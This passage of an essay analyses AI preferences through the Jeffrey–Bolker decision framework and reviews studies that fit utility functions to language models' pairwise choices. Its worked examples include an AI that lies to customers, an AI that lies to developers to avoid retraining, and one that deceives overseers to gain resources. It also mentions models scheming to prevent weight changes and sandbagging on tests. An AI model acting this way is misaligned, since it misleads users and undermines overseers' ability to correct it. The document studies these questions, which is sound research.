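Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker link that doesn't depend on length. She accepted that any behaviour could be coherent under some preferences, but argued that it can still be incoherent given the preferences an agent actually has. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays 6 dollars a week for classes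 its user can't attend. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence, but if it actually wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

Grace thinks that such changes usually leave an agent close to where it started, so the program would buy memberships more carefully rather than come to value some peculiar sequence of purchases. It would also pursue its aims more effectively because it would waste less. This seems right for systems that already have something like preferences, but it leaves open how strong the pressure is, and Grace notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. It also doesn't apply to the robot if the robot's movements don't come from preferences.

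### Twitching and telling the truth

In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent's own acts are among its propositions, so we don't have to choose between states and histories. We can give "I twitch now" a desirability of 10 and "I do something else now" a desirability of 0. Averaging requires only that the desirabilities of the different ways of twitching, weighted by credence, average to 10.

Assigning twitching a value of 10 doesn't by itself show that the robot cares about twitching. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is watching if it twitches. If twitching is worth 20 with an audience and 0 without one, the average is still 10, but the robot wants an audience. If twitching is worth 10 either way, the audience doesn't matter. We can say that an agent values an act for its own sake if the act makes things better whatever else we suppose to be true.

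This allows an AI to value telling the truth for its own sake, which designers may want. For example, an AI that sells insurance might value a sale at 10 and an honest answer at a further 3. It might believe that the customer will buy with probability 0.5 if it tells the truth and 0.9 if it lies.

D(tell the truth) = 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 3 = 8

D(lie) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

So the AI lies. If honesty is worth 5 to it, telling the truth is worth 10, so it tells the truth. But if it then learns that this customer will buy only if it lies, telling the truth is worth 5 and lying is worth 10. The AI will be honest whatever the odds of a sale only if honesty is worth more to it than the sale. The designers can't simply set the desirability of telling the truth to 10 and change nothing else, because it has to equal the average desirability of everything that might happen if the AI tells the truth,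 weighted by probability.

The result also depends on which proposition about honesty the AI values. Suppose its developers ask whether it has a fault. If it answers truthfully, they will retrain it, which will happen to make it lie five times next year. If it lies now, they will leave it alone and it will never lie again.

| What the AI values | Desirability of telling the truth now | Desirability of lying now |
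|---|---|---|
| "I tell the truth now" at 10, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Each lie it ever tells at −1 | −5 | −1 |
| "I never lie" at 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that wants as few lies as possible would lie to avoid retraining that would make it less honest, while one that cares only about never lying is indifferent between lying and being retrained. An AI that cares only about not lying now tells the truth and accepts retraining, which is probably what its developers want. But "now" refers to a different time each day, so its preferences change. On Monday it would give up the chance to be honest on Tuesday for a penny, and on Tuesday it would pay much more to get the chance back. A seller could exploit this. As Ngo pointed out, though, the coherence theorems concern preferences at one time and don't require an agent's preferences to stay the same.

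### Is this a gain over histories?

A utility function over histories can produce every row of the table. For the first row, it gives 10 to each history in which the AI answers truthfully on the day in question and 0 to the others. Shah's construction uses functions of this kind, so the Jeffrey–Bolker framework makes no new behaviour possible here.

The Jeffrey–Bolker description needs two numbers and the statement that nothing else matters. That is about as long as a utility function written as a single rule, "10 if the answer is true, otherwise 0", so Fernandez's test can't distinguish the two. The Jeffrey–Bolker description is much shorter than a table that lists the utility of every history. If a history consists of twenty yes-or-no facts, that table has 1,048,576 entries.

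The two approaches differ more in what the agent has to represent. If histories are physical, as in Demski's reductive utility, the utility function has to identify lies from the movements of particles. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent needs the concept of a lie and credences about when it applies. It can know every physical fact about a conversation and remain unsure whether a true but misleading answer was a lie. Its designers still have to give it the right concept, since an AI that doesn't count misleading answers as lies will keep misleading people.

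The Jeffrey–Bolker framework defines preferences over propositions, so it treats "I told the truth" and "there are many paperclips" alike as things an agent can prefer. This is easy to overlook when starting from a utility function over "outcomes", because people tend to picture outcomes as future states, such as the number of paperclips in the world, and preferences about conduct then look like exceptions. Anyone who argues that an AI will care only about future states has to explain why it would have no other preferences.

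### Paperclips in 2100

Suppose an AI assigns a desirability of 10 to "there are many paperclips in 2100" and 0 to its negation. Its credence that there will be many paperclips is 0.6 if it gains extra resources, such as money and computers, and 0.1 if it doesn't.

D(gain resources) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

D(don't gain resources) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

The AI prefers to gain resources, just as it would if we gave it a utility function. This familiar instrumental argument for seeking power doesn't require complete worlds or a function over physical states. Rotating the AI's credences and desirabilities would change the 6 and the 1 but not their order. The argument also applies to any goal other than paperclips that the AI thinks is more likely to come about if it has more resources.

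If the twitching robot values only "I twitch now", extra resources don't raise its credence that it twitches now, and pausing to collect them means not twitching. But a robot that valued its total number of twitches could twitch for longer if it first secured its power supply.

An AI may care about both paperclips and honesty. Suppose it can gain the resources only by deceiving its overseers, and that honesty adds a fixed amount to the value of whatever else happens. Being honest is worth 1 plus that amount and deceiving is worth 6, so honesty has to be worth more than 5 to prevent the deception. If many paperclips were worth 100, honesty would have to be worth more than 50. Valuing an act directly can outweigh an instrumental reason against it, but that reason remains and grows with the stakes.

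Coherence therefore permits both the AI that seeks resources and the robot that ignores them, so we need some other reason to expect one over the other. Shah notes that Omohundro's case for the basic drives starts by assuming that an AI has goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Bales concludes that working out which goals an advanced AI is likely to develop, if any, sometimes matters more than a formal model of how it decides.

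Yudkowsky has replied that training supplies the reason. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, usually grades later results, so a system that runs in circles scores poorly. He thinks such training would remove strange preferences for circular histories. As evidence, he cites the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too disorganised to do it. This is a good reason to expect AIs trained on long tasks to care about results, but it depends on how developers train them and doesn't show that they will care only about results.

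### Several things a mind could grow into

In December 2024, Anna Salamon asked on LessWrong, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* A VNM-agent, in her sense, has a fixed utility function and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Language models had sometimes schemed to prevent changes to their own weights, and she wondered whether any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to do this, or whether the models were imitating people's predictions about AI.

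Salamon guessed that several simple mathematical pictures of a mind could each reinforce themselves for a while, because those who believe in a picture get better at acting as it describes. She tentatively offered an economy as an example. It has no fixed utility function, since its members gain and lose influence. It also violates independence. Someone who cares about a possible flood may spend money preparing for it and have less influence if it doesn't come, so adding a chance of a flood changes the economy's preferences for the case where no flood comes. Economies nonetheless become more powerful over time. Salamon didn't know how an economy could protect itself against invaders and thieves, but she didn't know how a VNM-agent would keep parts of itself from acquiring their own goals either.

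Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, thought the standard Dutch book arguments were good enough. He said that neither people nor AIs know exactly what they care about, but that he would still refuse to pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back unless he really liked riding in taxis, which is the exception Ngo's traveller relies on. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes answered that the argument was circular, because it applies only to an agent whose preferences are exclusively about the distant future. Any other agent, he said, can admit to being exploitable by that standard and carry on as before.

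Byrnes proposed replacing "acts somewhat like a VNM-agent" with "cares about what will happen in the future". He thinks an intelligent mind must care about the future to some degree, and that this is enough to give it instrumental reasons unless its other concerns override them. He had seen no good argument that concerns about the future will displace all others as a mind becomes more reflective, as some people expect. An agent that wants to be helpful will usually reject a plan to stop wanting to be helpful, because the plan looks bad by its present values.

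He did see a problem in competition because, other things being equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will produce more of them than one that also cares about leaving people in control. Salamon doubted that such an AI would always fill the world with copies of itself. A mind that wants to map one branch of mathematics might do better by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take a lot of resources.

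Other participants thought that pressure from money pumps was real but that a mind also faces pressure to be fair to its parts and to cooperate with others. In Scott Garrabrant's example, a couple who want a decision to be fair to both of them might prefer tossing a coin between his choice and hers to having either one for certain. If the only outcomes are "his choice" and "her choice", von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms rule this out. So does the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, because "his choice or her choice" can't be more desirable than the better of the two. The couple are consistent in either theory if "his choice, after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "his choice". Salamon found it more natural to say that they violate independence. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework makes the finer description easy to state, but it doesn't explain why a mind made of many parts would come to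 value fairness.

One participant expected a single elegant theory to replace the VNM-agent, as Darwin's theory brought order to biology. Salamon replied that biology often has several workable solutions to one problem, such as eyes and sonar.

Another answer proposed the Jeffrey–Bolker framework as a stable alternative, for the reasons that Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein set out at length in early 2025. This answers Salamon's question very broadly, because the AI that wants paperclips in 2100, the honest insurance seller and the twitching robot can all have Jeffrey–Bolker preferences. To predict which of them a mind will become, we need to know which propositions its training and surroundings lead it to value.

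## Language models asked to rank outcomes

If training determines which propositions an AI values, one way to identify them is to ask the AI. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which they preferred from pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers concluded that large models have coherent value systems, and that coherence grows with capability.

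### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions and tested 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones. They presented two descriptions as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Because there were 124,750 possible pairs, they fitted their utilities to a sample of 8,965, chosen mostly from pairs that looked close in utility.

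They treated the utility of each description as a random number drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². This is called a Thurstonian model. The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances to fit the answers, then predicts answers to pairs it has not used.

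The fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs not used in the fitting, against 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Across all the models, this accuracy correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test used to measure capability. More capable models also had more transitive preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random preferences.

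The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively a model chose. GPT-4o averaged 90.3 per cent, while random answers averaged 58.7 per cent rather than 50 because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. But an indifferent agent also satisfies completeness, and a prompt that allows only two answers can't distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences.

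In one example, GPT-4o chose between 3,000 dollars and a car, and answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money at 10,000 dollars and the car at 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference at 3,000 dollars, but someone with a gap in their preferences, like the owner of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, could answer the same way. One way to test for indifference is to add 100 dollars, since an indifferent agent would then choose the money. The design of *Incoherent Values?* (2026) suits this kind of test because it compares each statement in a ladder of seven graded statements with a fixed statement. Indecision over a long stretch of the ladder would suggest a gap.

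### An election with two candidates

"You receive a kayak" is true in many possible worlds, so it is a proposition, and its value depends on what else the model expects to be true if it receives one. Mazeika and colleagues don't offer a Jeffrey–Bolker reading of their data, and they cite von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage but not Jeffrey or Bolker. They do acknowledge, as a limitation, that a model may assign little utility to "cancer has been cured" if it already believes that cancer has been cured. Jeffrey's theory predicts this, because a proposition the agent is sure of brings no news.

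Two tests examined whether the value of an uncertain prospect equals the probability-weighted average value of its parts. In one, the questioner supplied the probabilities, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. An example is a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. The gap between the prospect's fitted utility and the average was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.874 between gap and capability.

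Other prospects did not state probabilities, so the model had to supply its own. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues report that the gap between the two also shrank with capability, with a correlation of −0.676. These correlations show that the errors fall as models improve, but not that they become small.

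The election test is close to a test of averaging, but the paper doesn't say where the probabilities of the individual candidates came from. If the researchers chose them, a mismatch might mean only that the model assigned different probabilities. If they fitted the probabilities to the results, any value for the election between those of the best and worst candidates would pass. In a strict test, researchers would ask the same model for the probabilities separately and then check the average.

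Even then, a model's ranking may fit several pairs of credence and desirability. Suppose a party has two possible candidates, Ada and Ben, and a model has the attitudes in the second and third columns. Rotating these attitudes gives the other two columns, which fit the same ranking.

| Proposition | Credence | Desirability | Credence after rotation | Desirability after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
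| Ada wins | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Ben wins | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| The party wins | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The party loses | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.33 |

Both descriptions satisfy averaging and rank the four propositions in the same order. In the original description, a win for the party is 60 per cent likely to be a win for Ada. After the rotation, that probability falls to 37.5 per cent, but the model assigns a higher desirability to a win for Ada.

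The Thurstonian model infers distances between utilities from how often a language model's answers vary. If the answers vary more between "Ada wins" and "the party wins" than between "the party wins" and "the party loses", the original numbers fit better. This settles the matter only if answers vary most between options of similar desirability, an assumption that isn't part of Bolker's theory. The test with stated odds gives the assumption some support, since utilities inferred this way came closer to averaging correctly in more capable models.

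A further experiment suggests that models do use their own expectations. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then is either promoted or burns out and leaves. If working hard brings a promotion 70 per cent of the time, and a promotion is worth 10 and burnout −10, working hard should be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Larger models' utilities fitted this kind of calculation better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

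### What the models thought they were choosing

The most discussed results concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran their code found that GPT-4o-mini chose "You receive $30" over saving a person from terminal illness 68 per cent of the time. Its explanation, when prompted, was that the money would benefit it directly. The critic suspected that the model was treating the options as news about two events outside its control, rather than as a choice in which taking the money meant that the person would die.

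Preferring the 30 dollars can be reasonable if the options are read as pieces of news. Suppose a model is 99.9 per cent sure that someone is saved from a terminal illness, and assigns −1,000 to learning that nobody is, with no news worth 0. The values of the two possible pieces of news, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 0, so the news that someone is saved is worth 1,000 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 1. News of unexpected money could easily be worth more. Similarly, a model that cares equally about patients in two countries could value news of a rescue less if it comes from the country where it thinks rescues are more common.

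The critic then rewrote each option to state that the other would not happen, so that taking the money meant the patient died. GPT-4o-mini now chose to save the patient more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and both it and GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. In Jeffrey's theory, "I receive 30 dollars" and "I receive 30 dollars and the patient dies" are different propositions, so these answers don't contradict the earlier ones. But we can't use the exchange rates from the original prompts to infer whom a model would sacrifice.

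Mazeika replied that GPT-4o-mini always chose the life when he tried the original prompt, and that sums of money ranked near the bottom in the experiment. The paper also reports that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings and labels, and long stretches of unrelated code. These variations were meant to preserve the question's meaning, so they don't test the critic's change. The team later agreed that a model doesn't have a single utility function, and said that exchange rates moved much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering.

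The order of the options also affects the answers. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever option has that label. Mazeika and colleagues think models do this to express indifference, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a different standard, under which an indifferent model without a bias towards the first option gives each label half the probability. Averaging would improve the fit whether the pattern is a simple bias or a deliberate signal, because it cancels both.

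### Newer models and more cycles

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. So the main result extends beyond the models of early 2025.

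Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used harder comparisons and reached a different conclusion in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items, in both orders and under four wordings. The models judged which of two people a runaway car should kill, which joke was funnier, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B made cyclic choices, sacrificing a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

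Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain such results. Suppose each item has a fixed score and the same kind of random noise is added to every score. Then if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. The answers violated this condition for nearly every model and task, even when they held the wording and order fixed.

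Failing this test doesn't rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each description its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0.9 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then x beats y 51 per cent of the time and y almost always beats z, but x beats z only 63 per cent of the time. The condition fails even though there is one underlying ranking. But no choice of means and variances makes x usually beat y, y usually beat z and z usually beat x, so a cycle like the one with the athlete is evidence against a single utility for each outcome.

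Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. A model that is equally likely to use the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often. Mixtures like this often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking did. The estimated number of rankings ranged from one, for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, to nearly five, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway car task, although the method is less reliable at five.

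Several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where there is a right answer, so a second ranking may reflect a different belief rather than a different value. Cycles were probably rarer in *Utility Engineering* because random triples of its 500 descriptions are often easy to order. For example, an asteroid strike is worse than receiving a kayak.

Because models' choices are noisy, whether a model counts as coherent also depends partly on the standard used. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two, under which each choice must agree with a single ranking at least 50 per cent or at least 90 per cent of the time. A model that agrees with the ranking 60 per cent of the time on every choice meets only the lower standard. Models have done worse on tests of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms than the fitted utilities suggest. According to *Revealed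 Rationality*, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, though fewer in models that reasoned for longer, and Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books and money pumps that exploit models' inconsistencies.

### Asking for beliefs as well

To tell whether a model wants Ada to win or expects her to, we need evidence about its beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one number, representing the model's belief about a case, could reconstruct its answers to 16 prompts that asked for different judgements and decisions. For the most capable models it could, with an AUC above 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Those models' stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of the belief.

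Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer what a model cares about by asking for its probabilities and its decision, then finding the costs that would best explain the decision. If a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the risk of disease at 20 per cent or more, and never when it puts the risk at 5 per cent or less, it is acting as if a missed disease is between 4 and 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Different beliefs would imply different costs, so the inference depends on how accurately the stated probabilities reflect the model's beliefs.

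This method fails if the probabilities change with the stakes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this on six small models. In one case, a model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should intervene when the probability of dropout is at least 100 / 1,100, or about 9 per cent. The researchers kept the evidence the same and changed only the costs. The models often changed their stated probabilities and made decisions that didn't follow from them.

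Training the models to keep their original probabilities and choose accordingly made them substantially more coherent, including on subjects the training didn't cover. But the experiment gave the models the costs, so it tests whether a model can pursue goals it is given, not which goals it has. Yamin and colleagues describe larger, frontier models as fairly but not perfectly coherent in earlier tests of this kind.

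### From ranking to acting

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers are better evidence than choices between "A" and "B", but they are still only statements about what the model would do.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether the rankings affect effort. The researchers gave models four kinds of work, including essays and grant proposals, with prompts that mentioned outcomes the models had ranked high or low. A panel of three language models compared the results. No model did reliably better work on any task when the prompt mentioned an outcome it had ranked higher. The title of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* likewise describes a "utility-behavior gap", despite the accurate predictions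 of paired choices.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that a model can't strategically pursue a misaligned goal, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test, unless its preferences influence its behaviour. A consistent ranking of 500 descriptions doesn't establish that influence. Even if a model does act on its ranking, an overseer needs to know the model's credences to predict what it will do. A model that wants Ada to win may do nothing to help her if it thinks she is already certain to win.
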